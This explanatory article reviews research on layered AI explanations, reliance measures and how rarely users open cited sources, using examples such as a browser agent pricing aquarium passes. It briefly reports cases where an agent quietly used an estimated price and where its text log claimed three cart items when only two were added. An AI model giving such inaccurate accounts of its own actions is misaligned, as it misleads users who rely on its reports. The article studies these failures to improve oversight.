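# Layered and interactive explanations of AI outputs, and whether users check them

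## What a layered explanation is and what counts as checking it

A layered explanation presents the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system at several levels of detail. The user first sees a short result and can then open the material beneath it, such as the sources, the reasoning or a record of what the system did. Examples include chatbots that attach numbered citations to their sentences, assistants that keep their reasoning in a collapsed section, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in a browser or on a computer) that log every click. Designers offer the lower layers partly so that people can check the result. Experiments can test whether people do check and whether they catch more errors when they do, but these experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse.

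In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants asked Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans to visit four times in a year. In a layered answer to this question, the top layer is the savings in dollars. The second layer is a summary of how the agent arrived at that figure, and the third is the aquarium's price page, as a link or a screenshot. The bottom layer is the full record: the plan, the pages visited, the clicks, and screenshots taken along the way.

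The sum itself is simple:

savings = 4 × (two adult tickets + the five-year-old's ticket + the two-year-old's ticket) − price of the passes

Yet ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, which the formula multiplied by four. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct figure. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price by ticking a box. The dollar figure at the top doesn't show any of this. To find the estimated price, a user has to go down to the step where the agent supplied it.

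Opening a more detailed layer from a less detailed one is called a *drill-down*. The detailed layer may hold a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer. It may also hold an *action trace*, which is the record of what an agent did, such as pages visited, clicks, code run, and screenshots. The difference matters for checking because the model writes its own account of its steps, while a screenshot comes from the browser, and the two can disagree. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, ordering a pizza, the participant read and believed a text log that showed three items going into the shopping cart, but the cart in the browser had gained only two.

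*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a displayed explanation reflects what actually produced the output. A reasoning trace can be fluent and sensible but unfaithful, so a lower layer can itself be wrong. A later section covers the evidence that this happens.

### From data displays to AI answers

The best-known statement of the idea predates chatbots and comes from *The Eyes Have It*, in which Shneiderman (1996) gave designers of information displays a rule: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He repeated the line once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. He was writing about large collections of data, such as maps, film databases and medical histories. A user would view the whole collection, narrow it to a few dozen items, and click on one to see its details. He also wanted systems to keep a history of actions so that users could retrace their steps,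 and complained that most prototypes did not. An AI system's action trace is also a history, but it records the system's steps rather than the user's.

*Progressive disclosure*, the practice of showing the essentials first and the rest on request, is closely related to Shneiderman's rule. Nielsen applies it to AI in *Progressive Disclosure*. He says a chatbot should give its verdict in one short paragraph and put the reasoning trace and sources behind controls. An agent should first show the outcome and any action awaiting approval, and keep the full trace one click away. As evidence, he cites a 1984 experiment at IBM in which John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers blocked a word processor's advanced functions, and beginners learned more quickly how to type a letter.

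That experiment gives only limited support to layered AI answers. Carroll and Carrithers prevented errors by hiding functions that beginners could misuse. In a layered AI answer, the hidden material is what would expose an error the AI has already made, so hiding it could just as well do harm. How much to show first has to be tested separately, and the next section covers those experiments.

Researchers have applied both ideas to AI outputs. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 research papers. Its interface lets a reader move from an overview of concepts to a single claim and the passage behind it. The interfaces in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reveal a model's reasoning one step at a time. In *HANSEL* (2026), participants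 checked a web agent's answers and rated how useful they found its step-by-step record, its source links, and evidence pages with the relevant words highlighted.

In Shneiderman's displays, the overview and the details come from the same data. Someone who clicks on a film to see who directed it is exploring the collection and has no particular reason to doubt that the film exists. The top layer of an AI answer, however, is a claim that may be false, and the details may contradict it.

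The user of a layered explanation also has to do *verification*, which means trying to find out whether an output, or a step in it, is correct. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists typical forms, including comparing the output with outside sources, asking an expert and looking up the cited references. Only the last of these has to involve a drill-down. A parent could check the aquarium figure with a calculator and a phone call, or could open the price page just to see the opening hours. Counts of clicks on a lower layer therefore miss some verification and include some clicks made for other reasons.

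### Four measures that come apart

Studies of these interfaces mostly record whether people open a layer, how accurate their judgements are, how confident they feel, and how much time or effort they spend. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded all four in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no style questions, each with an answer from a supposed AI system that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

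Participants who opened a source often still missed the AI's error. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, those who clicked on at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who clicked on none. This gap can't all be attributed to clicking, because participants chose whether to click, and the more careful ones may have clicked more often. Participants who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08).

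Confidence is no better as a substitute. When a wrong answer came without sources, adding an explanation raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. The goal is good *calibration*, a match between how confident people are and how often they are right, so an increase in confidence is good only if accuracy rises with it.

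Time is the most ambiguous of the four. A user who takes longer may be reading the sources carefully or may be lost in the interface, and one who finishes sooner may have found the error faster or stopped looking. In their last study, which had only twelve participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a redesigned action trace with the ordinary one. Participants found errors faster with the new design and felt more confident, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, so measuring only speed and confidence would have made the redesign look successful.

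The measures can move in different directions within one experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, and the interface varied in how it displayed the model's uncertainty. Marking uncertain words made participants agree with the model more. Attaching uncertainty to each reasoning step did not change agreement, but it lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. It also reduced how often they searched the web or checked the links provided, although lower confidence might be expected to lead to more checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

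### One hundred answers

Accuracy is the measure closest to what matters, but a single accuracy figure can hide what a layered explanation is supposed to change. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of users sees them through interface A and another through interface B, and users can accept or reject each answer.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 70 |
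| Right answers rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 13 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 83 | 83 |

Both groups make 83 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepted every answer unread. B's users catch 13 of the 20 errors and A's users catch 5, but B's users also reject eight more correct answers. With these numbers, interface B is better if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, as it would for a drug dose, and interface A is better if the reverse is true.

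*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe behaviour, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from trust, which is a state of mind. A person may distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

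Studies should therefore report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) does this. Its 208 participants saw an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and decided each time whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. From the combined figure, 54.6%, readers would have learned almost nothing about whether participants could tell the two apart. Many studies are less informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. Of these, 13 measured overreliance separately and only 8 did so for underreliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which alone cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate.

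Overall accuracy has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how often the AI errs. Keep the acceptance rates in the table and change only the mix. If half the answers are wrong, A's users make about 61 correct decisions in 100 and B's about 76. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, A's users make about 94 and B's about 86. The experiments by Kim, by Villavicencio and by Warren and their colleagues all made the AI wrong half the time, which flatters an interface that makes people suspicious. (The calculation assumes that people stay equally alert when errors are rare. They may well not.)

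If a user accepts an AI's answer but would have given the same answer alone, they have agreed with the AI without relying on it. To separate agreement from reliance, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Researchers can then measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. This design measures reliance more cleanly, but it fits layered explanations badly. The family asking about aquarium passes, for example, has no first answer to compare, since it asked because it did not know.

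### Asked to check, or left alone

The last distinction is between *instructed checking*, which researchers ask participants to do, and *spontaneous checking*, which users do of their own accord. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, checking was instructed because participants had to say whether each result was correct. Kim and colleagues told participants only that they could click on the sources, so the clicks were voluntary, though participants knew they were in a study and had a question to answer.

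Warren and colleagues' experiment falls somewhere between. Participants didn't have to open the evidence, but their whole task was to decide whether the AI's verdict was fit to use, and 64% of them opened both evidence documents for every claim. That is far more than in earlier studies with outside links. Part of the reason may be that the documents were in the same window, one click away, and part may be the task, but the data are not enough to separate the two effects.

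There is less evidence about checking in everyday life, and much of it is self-reported. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of those who answered the question about checking, about three quarters said they check AI output at least some of the time, but someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say the same. The researchers also note that few studies have looked at checking in everyday settings. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who had just spent an hour verifying an agent's work, doubted they would put in as much effort at home.

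Whether users were told to check matters a good deal when interpreting the results. Suppose interface B's users caught 13 of 20 wrong answers because an experimenter had told them to check. If only a quarter of users would check unprompted, and the rest would catch nothing, B's users would catch about 3 errors in 20 in ordinary use. Interface A would then be better, if its users caught their 5 without being told to check.

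## Choosing what the first layer shows

A user who never opens the lower layers has only the first layer to judge by. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which sets out design principles for AI explanations, reports that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". It therefore recommends layers for people who are tired or short of time, such as workers on a busy shift. But people who stop after one sentence won't see a warning in the second layer. Designers have to decide what goes in each layer and how to tell users what is there.

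### Sorting the material

In the aquarium example, the first layer needs the savings figure and anything that would change what the family does with it. That includes the agent's assumption about where the family lives and its estimate of the youth price, since an estimate that is $5 too high overstates the savings by $20. A better first layer would give the savings, then add that the youth price is an estimate and that the other prices are for visitors from outside the state. This adds one sentence, and a family that reads only the first layer still learns which number to look up. For the same reason, the first layer should show any request that the agent could not fulfil. A later section describes checklists that display such failures.

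The second layer should hold whatever the user needs to check the first. Here, that means the price page, open at the ticket prices, and a short summary of the agent's steps. The full log can go in a deeper layer, because it mainly helps someone who already suspects a mistake and wants to find where it began.

Users also need a reason to open the next layer. Researchers use the term *information scent* for the cues on a link or button that indicate what users will find if they open it. A button marked "Details" has very little scent. If it is instead marked "Youth price not found: see the page the agent searched", users know what they will find, and even those who never press it learn that the price wasn't found. Nielsen's definition of progressive disclosure also includes a clearly labelled second level.

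Designers must also choose which kind of explanation comes first. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes a tutoring system that explained its hints to students. Its designers wanted students to be able to open the explanation at different levels of detail without feeling overwhelmed, but found this very hard because three algorithms worked together to produce each hint. After a pilot study, they prioritized explaining why the system gave a hint over how the system worked. That order suits a student who wants to understand a hint, but someone deciding whether to act on an answer may first need to know what the system assumed.

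### The emotion meter

The proposal to explain AI systems through progressive disclosure goes back at least to Springer and Whittaker's 2018 paper, *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*. They built a web page called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of personal writing was. Its model had a weight for each of 600 words and added up the weights of those that appeared in the text. The ratings were rough, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

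Both versions of the page used the same model. One showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word as the user typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative.

In the first study, 74 people recruited online used both versions, each time writing at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. Before trying them, participants expected the version with coloured words to be somewhat more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred each version, and participants trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, but scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference. The experiment therefore gives little support to the usual argument that hiding detail saves effort.

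Hiding detail improved some people's opinion of the system because they misunderstood how it worked. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they did so because it took the whole text into account, but both versions scored words one at a time. The coloured words exposed the system's mistakes. One participant's most negative thought depended on the word "isolated", and the participant could not overlook that the meter had marked it as unimportant.

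Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides potential errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be reasonable for a mood-detection tool with nothing at stake, but someone who has to decide whether an answer is right needs a first layer that shows potential errors.

Their second study shows that detail can also cause problems. Twelve students thought aloud while using the meter. Six saw the coloured words as they typed, and six saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Several objected that the meter coloured too many unimportant words. Some were puzzled that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four thought the gauge and the colours contradicted each other. They had assumed that the gauge compared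 the number of positive and negative words, but one strong word such as "angry" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. In these cases the lower layer made people doubt the system when it was working as designed. When users have to accept or reject answers, doubts like these could lead to underreliance.

The idea for more layers came partly from one participant, who pressed the button, saw the coloured words and then asked whether it could be pressed again. Springer and Whittaker proposed a sequence in which each press reveals more:

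1. the overall rating;
2. one sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words;
3. the few words that contributed most;
4. the remaining words that contributed;
5. how the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model.

They sketched a similar design for medicine. The first layer would show a patient's predicted risk of disease with a short explanation. On request, the user would see the factors that contributed most, then similar patients and their outcomes. The last layer would let the user change the patient's details and see how the predicted risk changes. Both designs were proposals drawn from the two studies, which did not test them or measure whether layers help people catch wrong outputs.

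### Detail helps most when users are surprised

A short first layer does not automatically give people a usable overview. In the doctoral dissertation *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) returned to the student interviews and found that only half of those who saw just the gauge while writing had worked out how it operated. One suspected that it was responding to tone of voice or moving at random.

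Springer then ran an experiment with 41 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated how positive their own writing was and how positive the meter had scored it. The gap between the two ratings measured how far the meter's result was from what they expected. A larger gap was strongly correlated with lower perceived accuracy among people who saw only the gauge (−0.90), but only weakly among those who also saw the coloured words (−0.18). The regression results imply that the colours lowered perceived accuracy when the gap was under about one and a half points and raised it when the gap was larger.

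Springer interprets this as showing that detail reassures people who think the system is misbehaving and unsettles people who were content. This is less comforting if the explanation is meant to help people check the output. People generally know better than a word counter how positive their own writing is, so a large gap between their judgement and the meter's reading usually means that the meter was wrong. The coloured words made the meter seem more accurate in those cases.

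This may not mean that people were fooled. In the interviews, a student who had called the gauge inaccurate saw the colours and worked out that it had counted "my best friend" as positive in a passage about that friend's arrest. The student also became more forgiving of the error. A question about perceived accuracy cannot separate understanding an error from forgiving it.

Springer also reports that people looked longer at an explanation when the rating had violated their expectations, and spent less time on explanations as they saw them repeatedly. If people treat AI answers the same way, users will have little reason to open the deeper layers when a wrong answer looks plausible, and even less after weeks of use. This is a strong reason to show the estimated youth price in the first layer, because a wrong savings figure can look as plausible as the right one.

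### Whether layers reduce the load

Springer and Whittaker compared less information with more, but did not test whether showing the same content all at once differs from revealing it on request. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) varied the amount of information and the way it was revealed separately. Their 32 participants read summary or detailed explanations of an AI system's training data, with or without progressive disclosure. Participants then critiqued the system and rated how much they trusted it, how fair they found it, how well they understood it and how demanding the task was.

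The detailed versions raised trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them even though they found them more demanding. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, but it made participants feel they had learned more.

One reason may be that there was little overload to relieve. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that even the detailed versions averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale of load. The result might differ for a two-hour agent log.

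The gains were mostly in how participants felt. Anik and Bunt warn that perceived understanding can rise without real understanding, and they noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. To get an objective check, the researchers had participants list a system's strengths and weaknesses, then judged whether these critiques were accurate. But accuracy was hard to score because different people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also had no consequential decision to make, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have relied on the system less when it was wrong.

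Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), describes the experiment more favourably. According to the page, detailed content with progressive disclosure produced the best critiques, with a load close to that of the summaries, and participants preferred the summaries. The two papers contradict the page on load and preference, so its claim about critiques is weak evidence. Layout could still plausibly affect critiques. In an earlier experiment with 39 people and an automated hiring system, Anik and Bunt presented the training data either as a story or as questions and answers, and found that the format could affect how accurate the critiques were.

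*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites work by Nourani and colleagues suggesting that people form a more accurate picture of a system if they get a high-level explanation before detailed explanations of single cases. This supports showing an overview first, even if layers save no effort.

Research on office work gives another reason to keep the first layer clear. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals as they valued a company with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used the chat transcripts to estimate the mental load from the task's difficulty and the extra load from how the conversation presented information. The extra load was about three times as strongly linked to poor work as the load from the task's difficulty, and it was especially damaging for less experienced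 professionals. The strongest single predictor of worse work was the model switching to a different part of the task.

This suggests that related but unrequested material should go below the first layer, if it appears at all. But the study did not test layers, and it was observational, so someone who was already struggling may have produced both a confused conversation and a poor valuation. The researchers also estimated load from text and did not ask participants how hard they were working.

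### When a short notice is too short

A brief first layer can also raise a question without answering it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of people reading news articles that AI had edited or partly written. Everyone first read articles without a notice about the use of AI. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, and another read articles with a detailed one.

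For edited articles, the one-line notice said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which did not explain what the tool did. The detailed notice listed the tool's jobs, such as improving the language and suggesting facts to check. It also said that a journalist had approved the article, and it told readers where to report errors.

| Average per article | No notice | One line | Detailed |
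|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation duration | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Eye movements between fixations | 208 | 222 | 187 |
| Reported workload (out of 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

Readers with the one-line notice spent about 19% longer in fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) than readers with the detailed one, even though they had less to read. Reported workload and pupil size, a common sign of mental effort, hardly differed.

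Prajod and colleagues think the short notice left readers unsure what the AI had done, so the readers searched the article for signs of it. That is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Different people saw the short and detailed notices, and only 30 participants had usable eye-tracking data, so part of the difference may come from who was in each group. The researchers also didn't measure what readers understood or whether they checked any facts. If the extra looking was scrutiny, a designer who wants careful readers might welcome it.

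Although the researchers told participants to read the notice before each article, six of the original 40 later said that in at least one session they had not noticed it or had not read it. Three were in the one-line group and three in the detailed group. The researchers excluded all six, so the eye-tracking results describe only people who said they had read the notices. The share who miss a notice could well be higher in ordinary browsing, where nobody tells people to read it.

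In interviews, 22 of the remaining 34 participants preferred the detailed notice, but six said it was too long and that people would skip it, as they do cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that opens into a longer one. The experiment did not include that design, so their suggestion is evidence of what people like but not of how many would open the longer notice.

The quality of a detailed layer also depends on the information people put into it. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), people who used a structured form to describe how AI had contributed to their work wrote longer and more complete statements than people without one, and were no less comfortable disclosing AI's contribution. The study looked at the people writing the statements, so it doesn't show whether readers use the extra detail to check anything.

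### Warnings that tell people what to do

The main objection to progressive disclosure is that people may never see what it hides. One response is to put warnings in the first layer. In their companion paper, Anik and Bunt propose labels that state what an explanation is for and what it cannot do. A label on a description of training data might say that the description helps users judge how well the data covers different cases but cannot verify any single prediction.

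*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out a difficulty with this approach. Suppose an explanation lists glucose as the most important factor in one patient's prediction. A reader may conclude that glucose matters most for every patient. A note can rule that out, but readers could draw many other wrong conclusions, and no note can list them all. Notes also work only if readers understand them and know how to use them.

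Designers therefore have to choose which warnings to put in the first layer. A useful test comes from a related proposal by Anik and Bunt, that an explanation should make at least one sensible next step visible. "AI can make mistakes" fails this test because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't tell the user where to look. "The youth price is an estimate; check it on the aquarium's price page" passes, and because it appears only when the agent has made an estimate, users have less reason to learn to ignore it.

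## How often people open the sources behind an answer

Google's AI Overviews are short AI summaries that appear on many search pages, usually above the ordinary results and with links to their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. When a search page had a summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

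Pew had a list of the web addresses people visited but did not see their screens. The researchers therefore ran all 68,879 searches again in April, and 12,593 of them produced a summary. They saved up to three cited links from each summary and counted a click on a source if the next address the person had visited in March matched one of them.

A Google spokesperson disputed the results, objecting in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* to a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". The article's further objection, that 900 people and some 66,000 searches are a tiny share of Google's monthly traffic, is weak because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the total it covers.

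The article's complaint about timing is stronger. Google's summaries change often, and the writer got different links for the same question in two browsers. Pew would have missed a March click on a source that Google no longer cited in April, as well as any click on a fourth or fifth source. Another rule could have inflated the count, because Pew treated a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a source. The true rate is probably above 1%, but for it to be 5%, Pew would have had to miss four out of five clicks.

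Pew also found that people clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%). Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, which might attract fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the difference, using a regression on the same data that controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. For short queries that were not phrased as questions or sentences, the odds of a click were still about half as high when there was a summary. The gap narrowed as queries got longer. The regression covers only ordinary results, so it is not evidence for or against the 1% figure for cited sources.

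Participants also differed widely in how inclined they were to click. In the regression, someone more inclined to click than about 84% of participants had roughly five times the average participant's odds of clicking on a result after the same kind of search.

### A newspaper's readers

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate from a field experiment at *The Washington Post*. In late 2024, the newspaper randomly gave some readers an AI answer, with up to five cited articles, above its usual site search results. The study analysed the records of 37,561 readers. Readers in the group with AI answers opened a cited article as their next action after 14.3% of searches.

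| Next action (% of visits or searches) | Google, no summary | Google, summary | Post, no AI answer | Post, AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a cited source | – | 1 | – | 14 |
| Opened an ordinary result | 15 | 8 | 53 | 32 |
| Ended the session | 16 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| Searched again or went elsewhere | 69 | 65 | 26 | 32 |

Much of the difference is probably because people who search a newspaper's site usually want an article to read, while many people who use Google just want a fact. The newspaper's count is also broad, because it includes any article that an AI answer had cited earlier in the session, even if the reader reached it through the ordinary results. Readers without AI answers opened an article of any kind after 53% of searches, and those with AI answers did so after 46%. Readers may therefore have opened many cited articles that they would have opened anyway, so the 14%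 can't be taken as the rate at which they check answers.

### Hiding the summary

Pew compared searches that differed in more than the presence of a summary, so it could not show that summaries caused people to click less. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension only recorded what people did in one group, while in another it removed Google's summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in each of these groups later said they had noticed no change or were unsure.

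About 42% of searches triggered a summary, or would have if the extension had not removed it. In these searches, people made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search with the summary and 0.61 without it. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. The groups behaved alike in searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give slightly revised estimates: summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%.

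The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. When Google placed the summary lower down, people clicked equally often whether or not the extension hid it. But Google chooses the position, and it may put summaries at the top for the questions that a summary can fully answer.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the requirement. Those who stayed clicked even less, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

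Links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Sen described this as higher than Pew's figure in a podcast interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, but Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, not clicks. On the pages with summaries in Pew's data, people clicked on a source in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%, so about one click in nine went to a source.

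If Agarwal and Sen's 8% also refers to pages with a summary, the two studies found roughly the same share, and people made about three clicks on cited sources per 100 searches with a summary. If the 8% covers clicks from all searches, they made closer to ten. Either way, people in the experiment clicked more overall than those in Pew's data, possibly in part because the extension recorded every click on the results page, while Pew counted only the next page visited.

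Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. Agarwal cautions in the interview that the survey, given at the end of the two weeks, could have missed small gains in convenience. People can also be satisfied with incorrect information, and the experiment did not measure whether the information they got was correct.

### Rates in the laboratory

Laboratory studies can record smaller actions than a click, such as moving the mouse over a citation. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) counted this as a check. Its 303 participants each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and received answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and hovering over it revealed a web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%.

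Those checks came from 42% of participants. If everyone had had the same one-in-ten chance of checking each answer, about 64% would have checked at least once. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one. Checking looks far more common when counted by person instead of by answer, which may partly explain why so many people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check AI output even though click rates are so low.

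Participants rated each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some participants unknowingly received random citations taken from other people's questions. These also raised trust, but less than valid citations did. A random citation looks the same as a valid one until someone hovers over it, so the difference must come from the participants who hovered or from chance differences between the groups.

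People also gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the idea that trusting something means not monitoring it, so people check the answers they doubt. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise who checked, so some people may have trusted the answer at first and lost confidence when they saw where the citation led.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the references, so participants could choose how to assess the answers. Participants hovered over and clicked references most often in ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references.

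The students opened surprisingly few sources for people asked to judge accuracy. But there were only 12 of them, and one of the questions was why leaves change colour in the fall, which many students may feel able to judge without a source. It is also unclear from the paper's main text whether the rates are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking on 12% of references would mean about one click per answer, which is fairly diligent.

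Laboratory rates can also be far higher. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, most participants opened all the evidence. Each checking rate applies to a particular interface and task, so none of these numbers measures people's general tendency to check AI.

### Links that lead nowhere

People who open sources and pay attention to what they find should trust an answer less when its sources are bad. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some saw answers with reference links and others saw none. The researchers also randomly varied whether the links were valid or invalid, for example broken or invented.

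References raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer with a friend, and invalid links had the same effect as valid ones. Trust rose more among people without a college degree. The gain in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and policies against inflation.

This rules out that most participants opened the links, noticed the bad ones and trusted those answers less, but a few may still have checked carefully. If 10% of participants opened a bad link and each lowered their rating by one point on the seven-point scale, the average would fall by only 0.1, which is easy to miss. Many people checking badly could produce the same average.

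The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment were probably easier to catch than invented links. Someone who asked about the moon and saw the address of a page on an unrelated subject could tell at once that something was wrong. An invented link can have a sensible address, so a reader may have to open it to find that the page doesn't exist.

### What a click can show

The two experiments also differ on who checks. Ding and colleagues found more checking where trust was lower. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI's answers more clicked more and spent less time on each answer. The studies measured different actions on different questions, but together they suggest that people can click out of suspicion or interest. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their newspaper readers, who may have opened an article to verify the answer, to get more detail or to fill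 a gap. Readers who opened nothing may have been satisfied or lost interest.

A review article by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey covers hallucinated advice, meaning false information from an AI adviser. According to Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, the review distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. Research often confuses the three. Scepticism here means recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking.

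A parent who doubts the aquarium agent's savings figure might buy daily tickets without opening the price page, and a click log would not show that they had chosen not to rely on the answer. Another parent might open the page, overlook the youth price and buy the passes. The log would record a click on a source, even though this parent had relied on a wrong figure.

Hovering over a link shows its address, which is sometimes enough to judge the source. The address can show that a source is irrelevant, or that a medical claim comes from a shop selling the treatment, but it can't confirm a number or show that the source supports the AI's claim. Counting only clicks therefore misses some real checks, but including hovers also counts people whose mouse happened to cross the link. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

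Not clicking can also be sensible. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, gives the example of someone who asks Google when the next full moon is and needs only the answer. Reid runs Google Search and has an interest in playing down the loss of clicks, but the example is fair. Checking takes time, as the next section discusses, and a wrong answer about the moon seldom does much harm.

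Whether a 1% click rate is good or bad depends on which summaries users check. Suppose that one in 100 summaries contains an error that would lead to a harmful decision. A single click would be enough, but only if it fell on that summary. To judge the click rate, researchers would need to know which summaries were wrong and which ones mattered to the user. The studies of Google and *The Washington Post* didn't record either of these.

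Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* reports Reid's claim that AI summaries mostly remove "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves. Agarwal and Sen's data are evidence against this. If summaries removed mainly short visits, the remaining visits should have been longer, but the two groups had similar bounce rates and spent similar time on the pages they opened.

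Short visits may be the valuable ones for verification. Someone who wants to confirm an aquarium's youth price would open the price page, find the number and leave within seconds. Google's measure of "quality clicks" leaves out visits where the user quickly clicks back, so it would exclude this check but include a ten-minute visit spent reading about the animals.

To tell whether people checked a source or only skimmed it, researchers need to know what they found and what they did next. Researchers could randomly make some sources contradict the answer, then compare how often people accepted the answer after opening a contradicting source and after opening a supporting one. Skimmers would accept both about equally often, while people who checked would accept fewer of the contradicted answers.

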